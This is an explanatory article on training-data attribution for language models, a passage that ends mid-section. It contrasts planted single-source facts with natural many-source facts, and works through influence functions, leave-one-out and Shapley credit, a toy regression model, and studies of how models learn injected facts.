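# Planted facts with one source and natural facts with many in tests of training-data attribution

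## What attribution tests measure, and how many documents state a fact

Training-data attribution is the attempt to trace a machine-learning model's behavior back to the data that shaped it. For language models, which learn to predict text from very large collections of documents, that behavior is often a factual answer. If a model completes "Marie Curie was born in" with "Warsaw", for example, the task is to find the training documents responsible. The purpose may be to debug the model, to clean the data or, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues note in *Under the Influence* (2026), to credit and pay the people who own the text. Several methods produce lists of such documents, but the lists are hard to check because nobody knows the true sources of most answers beforehand. Experimenters therefore often write a fact themselves, add it to the training data and see whether a method finds it.

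*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses invented functions that each return the same answer for every whole number. One such function, here called f7, always returns v7. Both names are new additions to the model's vocabulary, so neither can have appeared in its earlier training data. In the smallest version of the test, exactly one document, about 140 words long, states that f7 returns v7. By contrast, dozens of differently worded articles may state Curie's birthplace, the paper's example of ordinary knowledge, and a web-sized corpus could easily contain thousands.

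The question of which document taught the model a fact has an answer for f7 but is badly posed for Warsaw. The model would almost certainly still answer "Warsaw" if we deleted any one article, because the others would remain.

The function is a planted fact, which experimenters add to the training data so that they know its sources. Planted facts are usually invented. Curie's birthplace is a natural fact, a fact about the world that appears in ordinary training text not written for the test.

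### Scores and deletions

An attribution method estimates how much each training document affected one particular output of the model. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a function that takes a query (here a question with its answer) and a training set of $n$ documents, and returns $n$ real numbers, one per document. Sorting these numbers ranks the documents by estimated effect.

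A proponent is a training document that supports a fact, but researchers use the word in two ways. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses it for any training example with a positive score, meaning that the method credits the example with lowering the model's error on the query. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) also uses it for examples that a dataset labels as stating the fact. "Annotated proponent" is a clearer name for these labeled examples, since a document can state a fact without affecting the model, or affect the model without stating the fact.

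What should the number estimate? The usual target is the leave-one-out effect: the change in the model's output when one training document is deleted and the model retrained. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, measure it on the loss, which for a factual question is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer:

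$$\text{LOO}(d,q) = L(q;\theta_{-d}) - L(q;\theta)$$

Here $q$ is the query, $\theta$ is the parameters of the model trained on all the documents, and $\theta_{-d}$ is the parameters of the model trained without document $d$. If deleting $d$ halves the probability of "Warsaw", the loss rises by $\ln 2$, about 0.69.

Group removal makes the same comparison, but deletes a whole set of documents together and retrains once. Most attribution methods have no separate score for a group. Park and colleagues point out that nearly all of them are additive, meaning that they predict a group's effect by summing its members' scores. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) tested such predictions on many types of groups in real datasets. The predictions correlated well with the actual effects even when they were far off in size, but the paper's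 theoretical analysis doesn't guarantee that this holds in general. Documents that all state one fact are an obvious concern, since each can substitute for the others.

### The influence formula

Retraining a language model once per document is out of the question. Many methods start instead from an approximation, the influence function, which Koh and Liang took from robust statistics:

$$I(d,q) = \nabla_\theta L(q;\theta)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(d;\theta)$$

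Divided by $n$, this estimates the leave-one-out effect. A positive value means that deleting $d$ would raise the loss on the query, so $d$ is a proponent. (Koh and Liang's own formula carries a minus sign, because they differentiate with respect to giving the document more weight rather than removing it.)

The left-hand factor is the query gradient, a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss on the query changes with that parameter. The right-hand factor is the same list for the training document $d$, and a training step on $d$ moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Without the middle factor, the formula is the dot product of the two gradients, which is large when a step on $d$ would also reduce the loss on the query and zero when the gradients are perpendicular.

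Either gradient can shrink to almost zero if the model already predicts an answer so well that further evidence barely changes its prediction, which is called saturation. The score is then close to zero too, even if the document states the fact plainly.

The middle factor is the inverse of $H$, the Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction around the trained parameters. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks movement in directions where the training data tightly constrain the parameters and enlarges it in directions where they don't. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points to the removal of $d$. Removing the lone document about f7 should meet little resistance, while removing a page about Curie meets resistance from every other page that gives her birthplace.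 So in principle, the formula accounts for how many documents state a fact.

The formula has two problems in practice. First, its derivation assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss. Koh and Liang found that it closely matched actual retraining for logistic regression on images of handwritten digits, where the assumption holds. But Sindlinger and colleagues note that developers rarely train language models to convergence, that the usual repairs to the Hessian make the formula estimate something other than the leave-one-out effect, and that this effect itself varies with the randomness of retraining. Second, a model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion rows and a billion columns, which is too large to invert. Much of the difference between the methods lies in what they use instead.

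TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, uses no Hessian. It takes the dot product of the loss gradients for the document and the query at several saved checkpoints, weights each product by the learning rate and adds them up. The sum approximates the total drop in the query's loss over the training steps that used the document. Hammoudeh and Lowd, in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), stress that this differs from a leave-one-out effect because the training set stays fixed throughout.

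TRAK, from Park and colleagues, replaces the network with a linear approximation and uses random projection to compress each gradient to a few thousand numbers. It then applies a known leave-one-out formula for logistic regression and averages the results over several models trained on random subsets of the data.

EK-FAC keeps the influence formula but approximates the Hessian layer by layer, building each block from much smaller matrices. Roger Grosse and colleagues were the first to use it for influence functions, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), on language models with at least 810 million parameters.

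*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces TrackStar. The method rescales each gradient by its typical size during training, compresses it, and reduces the weight of components that all the test questions share, such as their template. It then scales every gradient to length one so that long documents with large gradients do not fill the top of the list.

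Most studies of factual answers also run BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 doesn't use the model, so it would return the same list even for a model that was not trained on any of the documents.

### Retrieval tests and removal tests

A retrieval test needs facts with labelled sources. The experimenter ranks the documents by score and checks how high the labelled sources rank. One common measure, mean reciprocal rank, is the average over queries of one divided by the rank of the first labelled source. Yu and colleagues use Recall@N, the share of a fact's $N$ sources found among the $N$ highest-ranked documents.

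The choice between mean reciprocal rank and Recall@N matters when $N$, the number of documents that state a fact, varies. In a randomly ordered list of 1,000 documents, the only source of a fact lands on average around position 500. If fifty of the documents state the fact, the highest-ranked one lands on average around position 20. Mean reciprocal rank therefore overstates how well a method does on facts with many sources, whereas a perfect Recall@N requires all fifty sources to be in the top fifty.

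In a removal test, the experimenter deletes the documents that a method ranks highest, retrains the model and measures how far its answers change. This comes closer to what "responsible for the answer" ought to mean, but it takes far more compute. Two related tests take less. Park and colleagues train models on random halves of the data and check whether the method's scores, summed over each half, put the resulting models in the right order. Chang and colleagues train the finished model for one more step on a retrieved document and record how much the probability of the answer rises.

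Park and colleagues distinguish fact tracing, which means finding texts that support an answer, from behavior tracing, which means finding the texts that caused the model to give it. A method can pass a test of one and fail a test of the other. BM25 can do very well at fact tracing without any access to the model. But the model may still give the answer after the texts BM25 finds are deleted, perhaps because it had learned the fact earlier from other data. The list may also have been too short. If a fact has a thousand genuine sources, any ten of them make a perfect top ten, but deleting those ten may change almost nothing, and that would be a poor reason to fault the ranking.

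The opposite failure is also possible. Park and colleagues give the example of a model that can name the country with the largest pyramid after training on "The largest pyramid is in Giza" in one place and "Giza is a city in Egypt" in another. Neither sentence counts as an annotated proponent for that question. A method that ranked both sentences highest would score zero on retrieval, even though removing them could stop the model from answering correctly.

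### What "many times" can mean

The statement that a fact appears many times in the training data can describe any of three situations, and deleting a document has a different effect in each.

Repetition is the number of times the model trains on the same document. Chang and colleagues trained their models on each passage twice by making two passes over C4, a web corpus of 365 million passages. Repetition can strengthen the model's memory of a fact, but there is still only one document, and deleting it removes every repetition. The original form of TracIn adds one term per pass, so repetition adds to the credit that a single document receives.

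Redundancy, written $N$, is the number of different training documents that state the same fact. Yu and colleagues vary it directly and explicitly define it as the same knowledge expressed in different words and with different examples. Exact copies stored as separate files are a borderline case because they add no new wording but act like redundant documents when one is deleted. Garima and colleagues remark that deleting one copy is likely to have no effect, although the copies together matter.

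Indirect evidence is training text that makes an answer more likely without stating the fact. In an example from Akyürek and colleagues, a model can work out that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that mentions only Honolulu. Much indirect evidence is less closely tied to the fact. Chang and colleagues suggest that frequent mentions of "English" raise the chance of that answer to any question about a language, and Sindlinger and colleagues look for sentences that contain "capital of" with the wrong country. For Curie, the indirect evidence would include every page that calls her Polish and, more weakly, every biography that opens with its subject's birthplace. Because no one labels such documents as sources, they stay in the corpus after a removal test deletes the labelled ones.

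Counts for natural facts don't cleanly separate documents that repeat a fact from those that are only indirect evidence for it. Chang and colleagues estimate how common a fact is by counting the C4 passages that mention both of its entities. A passage can name Curie and Warsaw without saying she was born there, so this count only approximates $N$ and is probably too high for famous pairs. Labelled datasets can count one sentence several times. Akyürek and colleagues report an average of 83 proponents per query in their set of real facts, but that figure includes versions of the same sentence with different words blanked out.

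### Planted or natural, few or many

A fact's origin and the number of documents that state it are separate variables. All four combinations exist:

| | Few documents state it | Many documents state it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | An invented function, f7 returns v7, in one document (Yu and colleagues) | The same invented function in 50 differently worded documents (Yu and colleagues) |
| Natural | Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, a fact about a rarely mentioned person (Chang and colleagues) | Marie Curie was born in Warsaw |

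Natural facts often have few sources. Sindlinger and colleagues searched a corpus of 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for 7,731 facts from a benchmark, each linking two entities. The two entities occurred together at least ten times for only 601 of the facts. It is also easy to make planted facts with many sources. Akyürek and colleagues used real facts but also built a synthetic set about numbered, made-up entities, in which each fact they ask about has 62 proponents (training examples that support it).

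f7 and Curie's birthplace differ on both of the table's variables, whether the fact was planted and how many documents state it, so if a method does well on one and badly on the other, either variable could be the reason. Planted facts also tend to differ from natural ones in other ways. Invented names are rare words, which suits BM25. Invented facts have little or no indirect evidence behind them, and Akyürek and colleagues made theirs unrelated to any existing fact to ensure this. Researchers usually add planted facts late, in fine-tuning (a short extra round of training on a small dataset), when no earlier training has saturated their gradients.

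Some tests don't fit neatly into either row. For their set of real facts, Akyürek and colleagues looked for facts that an already trained language model did not know, then fine-tuned it on Wikipedia sentences that state them. They call this method "novel fact injection". The facts are true and nobody wrote the sentences for the test, but the experimenters chose when the model would learn them and could not rule out that it had already partly learned some of them.

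## A small calculation with one source and with a thousand

To see what redundancy does by itself, we can work through a model so small that nothing changes except the number of documents. It has one parameter, a weight $w$. A weight of 0 means that the model has no trace of the fact, and a weight of 1 means that it is certain. The training data are $n$ identical statements of the fact (so $n$ here plays the part that $N$ played above), and training picks the weight that minimizes

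$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w-1)^2+\lambda w^2$$

Each statement pulls the weight toward 1. The last term is a regularization penalty, a common device for keeping weights small, and it pulls toward 0 exactly as hard as $\lambda$ statements to the contrary would. The minimum lies where the derivative, $2n(w-1)+2\lambda w$, equals zero:

$$w=\frac{n}{n+\lambda}$$

We use $\lambda=1$ unless stated otherwise. The weight is then 0.5 with one statement, 0.909 with ten and 0.999 with a thousand.

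### Deleting one source, most of them or all of them

If we delete one statement and retrain, the weight falls from $n/(n+\lambda)$ to $(n-1)/(n-1+\lambda)$. Over a common denominator, almost everything in the numerator cancels and only $\lambda$ remains:

$$\text{LOO}(n)=\frac{\lambda}{(n+\lambda)(n+\lambda-1)}$$

This is the leave-one-out effect, measured on the weight instead of the loss to keep the algebra short. The same steps give the effect of deleting any $k$ of the $n$ statements, which is $k\lambda/\big((n+\lambda)(n-k+\lambda)\big)$.

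| Sources, $n$ | Delete one | Delete 90% | Delete all | Influence estimate for one | Shapley share of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.409 | 0.909 | 0.008 | 0.091 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.009 | 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

The first column of effects shows most of the difficulty with natural facts. Deleting a fact's only source changes the weight by 0.5. If the same document is one of 1,000 like it, deleting it changes the weight by a millionth, although its text and the training procedure are the same.

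Deleting 900 of the 1,000 sources lowers the weight by only about 0.009, roughly as much as deleting one source of ten. Deleting 990 lowers it by 0.09, and deleting 999 lowers it by 0.499. Whichever document remains accounts for the other half of the weight.

### Why the single effects do not add up

The effects of deleting each of the 1,000 sources alone sum to about 0.001, but deleting them all together changes the weight by 0.999. The sum therefore underestimates the group effect by a factor of 1,000. In general this factor is $(n+\lambda-1)/\lambda$, so a stronger penalty reduces the error. With $\lambda=100$, the factor is about 11.

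People add scores anyway because it takes little compute. As *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) explains, one can score each document once per query and then take the top of the list for a group of any size.

Whether the sum is too small or too large depends on where we start. The first source added to an empty training set raises the weight by 0.5. Multiplying by 1,000 predicts a rise of 500, but the actual rise is 0.999. The curve $n/(n+1)$ is steep at the beginning and almost flat at the end, so multiplying a step measured at either end gives a poor estimate of the total change. This resolves an apparent contradiction in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, where Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) write that additive scores overestimate the effect of near-duplicates but underestimate the effect of removing similar examples. The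 overestimate concerns adding the examples.

The influence function has its own error, even for one document. Sindlinger and colleagues derive it by giving the document a small extra weight $\epsilon$ in the average training loss, measuring how fast the model changes at $\epsilon=0$, and extrapolating linearly to $\epsilon=-1/n$, which removes the document. In the toy model the result is $\lambda/(n+\lambda)^2$. For a lone source this gives 0.25, half the true effect, because the model's weight falls faster as the document's share of the loss approaches zero. At $n=1{,}000$ the estimate is within 0.1% of the true effect. Redundancy therefore makes the influence function more accurate for a single document but makes the sum over all the documents less accurate.

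The formula also shows why the effect shrinks roughly as $1/n^2$. The document's own gradient is $-2\lambda/(n+\lambda)$, which gets smaller as the model fits the fact more closely (saturation). The inverse Hessian contributes another factor of about $1/n$, because the other documents resist changes to the weight. If a method multiplies gradients at the trained weight and leaves out the Hessian, its scores shrink only as $1/n$. Two methods could therefore rank a fact's sources in the same order and still differ a thousandfold in the ratio of a redundant source's score to a lone source's.

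### Which number for which purpose

When a model has a thousand sources for an answer, the answer has more causes than it needs. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it is why several sensible measures of "effect" give different results.

Leave-one-out is the right measure for a publisher who wants to know whether withdrawing one article would change the model. For a fact with 1,000 sources it wouldn't, so a millionth is an accurate answer. Someone who wants the model to lose the fact needs to know the effect of deleting all its sources. The figure for deleting 900 of the 1,000 sources shows the effect of an incomplete clean-up, which is the usual case in practice because nobody finds every source of a natural fact. The influence estimate suits small changes, such as giving a document slightly less weight in training.

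None of these divides the credit. If the owners of 1,000 articles were paid according to single effects, they would get a total of 0.001 for a weight of 0.999. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids this. It adds the sources one at a time, credits each with the resulting rise in weight, and averages over all possible orders. In the toy model, the first source added gets 0.5, the second 0.167 and the third 0.083. Since every source is equally likely to take each place in the order, each gets an average of $w/n$, which is $1/(n+\lambda)$. (For $\lambda=1$, this happens to equal the sum of all the single effects.) *Data Shapley* (2019), which brought the rule to training data, proves that only a valuation of this form meets three conditions of fairness. One of them is that a document's value for two test questions together must equal the sum of its values for each.

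The 1,000 shares add up to 0.999, but they only divide a total and don't predict the effect of deleting documents. The 900 documents deleted above have shares that total 0.899, yet deleting them lowers the weight by only 0.009.

### Noise between retrainings

The calculation so far assumes that retraining on the same data always gives the same model. In practice, two runs give different models because the starting parameters and the order of the documents are random. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) warned that this randomness can make leave-one-out and Shapley rankings inconsistent from run to run.

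Suppose that the weight varies between runs with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.05. This is an assumption, chosen for illustration. To detect a difference $\delta$ between models trained with and without some documents, the usual sample-size formula for two groups gives the number of retrainings per group as

$$m=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For the removal of 900 of 1,000 sources, $\delta$ is 0.0089 and $m$ comes to about 500. That means 500 models trained on everything and 500 trained without the 900 documents. Removing 990 sources would take about five models per group. Removing a single one would take 39 billion. With a lone source, by contrast, the difference is ten standard deviations, and one run on each side would all but settle the matter.

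Experimenters can reduce the number of runs they need. If the two runs in each pair share a random seed, much of the noise cancels when we subtract one result from the other. A correlation of 0.9 within pairs would cut the 500 runs per group to about 50 pairs. Averaging over hundreds of facts also helps, as long as the facts don't all share the same noise.

Even so, measuring leave-one-out effects takes considerable computation. *LoRIF* (2026), which introduces an attribution method, checks it against true leave-one-out effects on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The training set had just 1,024 text sequences. For each of 50 seeds, the experimenters trained one model on all the sequences and 50 more that each omitted one, keeping the starting parameters and batches matched within a seed. Measuring the effects of 50 deletions therefore took 2,550 training runs.

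Averaging over seeds also changes the question. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for studying how models change during training, distinguishes asking what would happen if we reshuffled the data and retrained from asking how each example affected one particular model in the run that produced it. Data from late in training has more influence, so a document near the end of the actual run may affect that model but have a negligible effect on average.

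### What the toy model leaves out

Real articles about Curie differ in wording and in what else they mention, so their gradients point in somewhat different directions and each can only partly replace the others. Deleting a single article should therefore matter more than the table suggests. A language model also stores many facts in the same parameters, so deleting documents about one fact may change the model's answers about another.

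Indirect evidence reduces the group effect, and we can add it to the calculation. Suppose that a fact has 1,000 labeled sources and that unlabeled text supports it as strongly as ten more statements would. Deleting all 1,000 labeled sources then leaves a weight of 10/11, or 0.909. The group effect drops from 0.999 to 0.09, which may partly explain why accuracy fell by less than four percentage points when Sindlinger and colleagues filtered supporting sentences out of two corpora. An invented fact has little indirect support, so the toy model probably describes planted facts better than natural ones.

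The shape of the curve is perhaps the most doubtful assumption. In the toy model the first statement always has the largest effect, but a language model may need several statements before it can answer at all. Patel, Karimireddy and colleagues analyze thresholds of this kind in *When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* (2026). If a fact needs ten statements and has exactly ten, deleting any one of them prevents the model from learning it, so each has the full effect. If it has eleven, deleting any one has no effect. If it has only one, the model never learns the fact and there is nothing to attribute, so a test with a single planted document can fail for a reason unrelated to the attribution method.

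### Group effects in trained models

Koh and colleagues found that summed influence correlated well with actual retraining in regularized logistic regression, a linear classifier. In each of five datasets, including hospital records, spam and handwritten digits, they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training points. Most of the groups were meant to be hard cases, made of points that had similar features, similar gradients or a large influence on the same test example. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are the same, was between 0.89 and 0.99. It was between 0.77 and 0.86 for natural groups, each made up of the examples that one crowdworker wrote in a set of 392,702 sentence pairs. The predicted effects were mostly too small, as in the toy model.

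The rankings held up surprisingly well, probably because an error in size does not harm a ranking if it is similar for every group. When we delete $k$ of $n$ sources in the toy model, the summed influence is too small by a factor of $(n+\lambda)/(n+\lambda-k)$. This factor is only 1.33 when we delete 250 of 1,000 sources, but 1,001 when we delete all of them. Koh and colleagues prove a version of this formula for copies of one training point and note that the factor is large when few similar points remain. They then use the formula to construct artificial data on which the correlation is poor.

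Facts with different numbers of sources closely resemble that artificial data. Suppose one fact has a single source and another has 1,000, and we delete all the sources of each. Summed influence predicts an effect of 0.25 for the first and 0.001 for the second. The actual effects are 0.5 and 0.999, so summed influence ranks the two facts in the wrong order. Correlations as high as 0.99 therefore don't show that summed influence is reliable in a test that compares planted facts with natural ones.

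Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, looked for the $k$ training examples whose joint removal changes a prediction the most. For linear regression they prove that deleting all $c$ copies of an example has

$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of deleting one. Here $h$ is the example's leverage, meaning how strongly it pulls the fitted model toward itself. In the toy model $h=1/(n+\lambda)$, and with 1,000 copies the ratio is 1,000,000, in agreement with the table. They call this amplification. The opposite, cancellation, occurs when deleting two examples does less than deleting one of them.

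An obvious repair is to delete the most influential example, refit the model, score the rest again and repeat. Hu and colleagues tested this adaptive procedure on a regression dataset about concrete, a classification dataset and handwritten digits. At every subset size they tried, it found a more influential subset than a single pass of scoring did. The model for digits was a two-layer network, with results averaged over five training runs, so this is early evidence about neural networks at best. The procedure handles cancellation but can fail on copies. Suppose we can delete two documents and there are two facts, one stated in two documents and the other stated in one but counting half as much. Deleting either copy gains 0.167 and deleting the lone document gains 0.25, so the procedure deletes the lone document first and then one copy, for a total gain of 0.417. Deleting both copies would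 have gained 0.667.

Hu and colleagues also object to Park and colleagues' test of summed scores on random halves of the data. The test assumes that effects add up, so a method may do well on it by making the same assumption. The toy model also suggests that the test can only measure performance on facts with few sources. If a fact has one source, a random half of the corpus either contains it or doesn't, so the weight is 0.5 or 0. If a fact has 1,000 sources, the half contains about 500, give or take 16, and the weight varies by about 0.00006, which any realistic noise would hide.

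Newer evidence from neural networks supports summing scores less than the results for logistic regression do. Heo and colleagues built groups of similar examples and retrained without them, using six combinations of dataset and model. The models ranged from logistic regression to ResNet-9, a small image network. Summed influence correlated strongly with the actual effects on the digits but hardly at all in the harder cases, and summed TRAK and TracIn scores did about as well. Their method adds a term for every pair of examples in the group, which is large when the two examples push the model in similar directions. This gave the highest correlation in all six cases, with a gain of up to 0.67.

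The correction would still not fix the estimate for a fact with 1,000 sources. It accounts for the curvature of the outcome but extrapolates the change in the parameters linearly, which causes the error in the toy model. If we take the squared error $(1-w)^2$ as the outcome and delete all 1,000 sources, the corrected estimate is 0.000003, while the true change is almost exactly 1. Recomputing the Hessian without the deleted group does work in the toy model, and Koh and colleagues found it accurate on most of their datasets, but it requires a new matrix inversion for every group.

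Redundancy also makes attribution scores a poor guide to which documents to keep. Patel and colleagues prove this with a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example, so it needs only one example per location. Suppose there are eleven locations with ten duplicates each, and one location is slightly more valuable than the others. Each duplicate's Shapley score is a tenth of its location's value. The ten highest scores therefore all belong to the same location, and a model trained on those ten examples gets only that location right. Choosing one example from each of ten locations would get ten right. Leave-one-out scores don't help either, because they are zero for every example that has a duplicate.

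The theorem covers any number $k$ of selected examples, and in the worst case either score achieves only about $1/k$ of the best possible value. The guarantee depends on what Patel and colleagues call curvature. Each example has a ratio of its value when all the others are present to its value alone, and the curvature is one minus the smallest of these ratios. At a curvature of 0, picking the examples with the highest leave-one-out scores guarantees at least 63% of the best value. A fact with 1,000 sources in the toy model has a curvature of 0.999998, which lowers the guarantee to 0.0002%. The paper's experiments, on logistic regression and a small image network, concern a different point, that additional data shows diminishing returns more reliably once the training set is large.

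Heo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, on 13,534 examples selected from about 270,000 instruction examples, and averaged its scores on seven tasks over five runs. Random selection gave 63.0, selecting the examples with the highest individual influence gave 57.3, and the version that penalizes similarity gave 66.9. On grade-school arithmetic, the gap between random and highest-influence examples was much larger, with scores of 46.8 and 19.4. The experiment did not test facts directly, but it shows that ignoring overlap between examples can do more harm than the influence scores do good.

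Patel and colleagues recommend removing duplicates first, or scoring whole clusters of interchangeable examples instead of single ones. For facts, a cluster would be all the documents that state the same fact. Experimenters who planted the fact already know which documents those are. For Curie's birthplace, they would first have to find the documents, which is what they wanted the attribution method for.

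## Invented facts planted in one or a few documents

An invented fact stated in only one document is the easiest case for attribution, because the experimenters know its source, and deleting that document and retraining should remove the fact from the model. Planted facts can also save computation. If 200 invented facts are unrelated, an experimenter can delete the sources of 100, retrain once, and use the other 100 as a comparison.

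All this assumes that the model learned the fact, and a single document may not be enough for that. Before trusting such a test, we need to know how many documents state each fact, how often the model trains on each document, and whether it can then give the answer.

### What one exposure leaves behind

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Hoyeon Chang, Park and colleagues (2024; not the group that built TrackStar) tracked step by step how models learn invented facts. They had GPT-4 write passages about fictional things, such as a government of Mars. They then resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open language model with published intermediate checkpoints, and added the passages to its ordinary batches of 2,048 text sequences. They inserted some passages once and others ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or in a new paraphrase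 each time. Each fact therefore appeared in one document seen once, one document seen ten times, or ten documents seen once each.

To measure learning, they wrote 1,800 sentences for the model to complete, fifteen per passage, and recorded the log-probability of the right ending. A third of the sentences came straight from the passage, a third reworded it, and a third required combining several of its statements.

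The log-probability jumped soon after the model trained on a passage and then sank again. The gain was largest for sentences copied from the passage and smallest for those that combined statements. To track the loss, Hoyeon Chang and colleagues computed the fraction of the gain that was left $t$ steps after the last peak:

$$R(t)=\frac{\ell(t_{\text{peak}}+t)-\ell(t_{\text{before}})}{\ell(t_{\text{peak}})-\ell(t_{\text{before}})}$$

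Here $\ell$ is the log-probability of the right ending and $t_{\text{before}}$ is the last step before the model first met the passage. The fraction falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of $t$:

$$R(t_2)-R(t_1)\approx -a\log\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

Most of the forgetting thus happens early, and a larger $a$ means faster forgetting. For a seven-billion-parameter model about 500 billion tokens into its training, $a$ was 0.25 for copied sentences after ten duplicates and 0.21 after ten paraphrases. For sentences that combined statements, it was 0.20 after duplicates and 0.15 after paraphrases. Duplicates gave the larger boost at first, but by step 2,000, more than 1,000 steps after the last injection, the two conditions were at a similar level. The advantage of paraphrases was less clear late in pretraining. At the last checkpoint, the model forgot reworded sentences equally fast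 in both conditions and forgot sentences that combined statements faster after paraphrases.

If we extend the fitted line, it reaches a point where none of the gain remains. Hoyeon Chang and colleagues suggest that a model cannot learn a fact whose mentions are further apart than this, however long it trains. They call this limit a learnability threshold and caution that its true value may differ from their estimate. The threshold also depends on batch size. With batches of 128 sequences instead of 2,048, a single exposure had a larger immediate effect, but the gain was projected to disappear dozens of times sooner.

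If a model is trained on a passage once, early in training, and later forgets it, TracIn can still credit the passage with the initial gain, even though its leave-one-out effect on the finished model may be close to zero. Researchers who plant facts in fine-tuning mostly avoid this problem because they test the model soon after training it on those facts.

The experiment measured the probability of an answer, rather than whether the model gave that answer. A rise in the probability of "Zorgon" from one in a million to one in ten thousand is a large gain in log-probability, but the model will still answer with something else.

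It also did not include a second model trained without the passages. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, using the developers' data order, and replaced a small part of the data with new documents. The documents came in 7,814 pairs, matched for length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which document in each pair went in. The developers' original run served as the control.

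For 4,832 pairs of unseen documents, one exposure raised the log-likelihood by 0.0221 nats per token, making each token about 2% more probable on average. The effect is clear across thousands of documents but weak for any single one. Even with the control run for comparison, the main test identified only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a 1% false-positive rate.

Indirect evidence had a larger effect than training on the paper itself. Scientific papers that neither run had trained on gained 0.0421 nats per token in the altered run, which Banaei and colleagues attribute to the other papers they had inserted. Training on a particular paper added another 0.0232. Without the matched papers that neither run had trained on, most of a trained paper's gain would have looked like the effect of training on that paper.

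The effect of repetition grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of exposures, up to the maximum of 32 tested. In the toy model, the first statement produces half the effect and each further one adds less. The proportional growth supports the earlier doubt about the shape of the toy model's curve, although it comes from repeats of one document rather than from different documents. It also concerns traces of a document, not recall of a fact. A paper's text can become 2% more predictable through its notation and phrasing while the model still can't answer any question about the paper.

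### How often a model must meet a fact before it can use it

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) did test answers in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*. They built BioCite, a collection of 100,000 short documents about made-up people. Each document mixes facts about two to four people, such as where one was born and where another works. Each fact occurs in exactly one document, which in principle makes this the cleanest possible single-source design.

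TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, was trained on each fact about thirty times, because it made ten passes over three versions of each document, each with the sentences in a different order. After further training on questions about half of the documents, it correctly answered 80.9% of questions about the other half.

Khalifa and colleagues explain that they used several versions because language models struggle to answer questions about a fact unless training has shown it in different formats or positions. Their experiment supports the claim about positions, since the model answered more questions correctly when they copied each fact into more randomly chosen documents. The sentences came from fixed templates, so only their position and the text around them changed, and BioCite doesn't measure how much rewording would have helped. Copying a fact into other documents also gives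 it more than one source.

BioCite was meant to teach a model to name its own sources. In the most successful version, every training sentence was followed by its document's identifier, and the model had to give that identifier after its answer. Accuracy rose to 88.8%, but the model ranked the right identifier first for only 47.3% of the questions it had answered correctly. Copying facts into more documents improved the answers but did not change the citations, while reordering whole documents improved the citations. A model can evidently learn a fact well without learning its source, even when the source appears thirty times in training.

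A model that sees each document only once needs many more documents to learn a planted fact. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) invented Heritage Pie, an Argentine dish containing pheasant. They wanted the owners of a text collection to be able to detect whether someone had trained on it. They trained a 160-million-parameter model from scratch in a single pass over 100 million tokens, and varied the number of documents about the pie. To test whether the model had learned the facts, they compared its loss on the correct statement with its loss on 1,000 versions that named other countries and ingredients.

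The true statement stood out reliably at every document length only with 256 or more documents, although longer documents needed fewer. The effect was weaker when the training data contained ten times as much other text. Such a small model may well be a poor guide to larger ones. In BioCite, by contrast, one document in three arrangements was enough, because the model was trained on it repeatedly.

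Cui and colleagues also found that varied wording made the fact slightly harder to detect than exact repetition, at least until the number of documents became large. Their experiment and BioCite measured different things, which is why the results seem to contradict each other. Exact repetition helps a model predict one fixed sentence, which is close to what the pie test measured. Answering a question in other words, as in BioCite, requires a more general grasp of the fact.

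### FakeWiki has more than one source per fact

FakeWiki, the benchmark in *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026), looks like a single-source test. It consists of 3,537 encyclopedia articles that three language models wrote about people, places and concepts that don't exist. An automatic check removed titles that seemed to belong to something real. For each article, Li and colleagues generated five questions with answers of at most five words. An attribution method then receives the trained model's answer, usually with the question, and has to find the article the answer came from.

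Each article also has variants. Paraphrases state its facts in different words. "Retro-generated" documents hide the five answers in an article on an unrelated topic, for example by putting them in a footnote or using a synonym. "Anti-documents" keep the topic and most of the wording but delete or change the facts that answer the questions.

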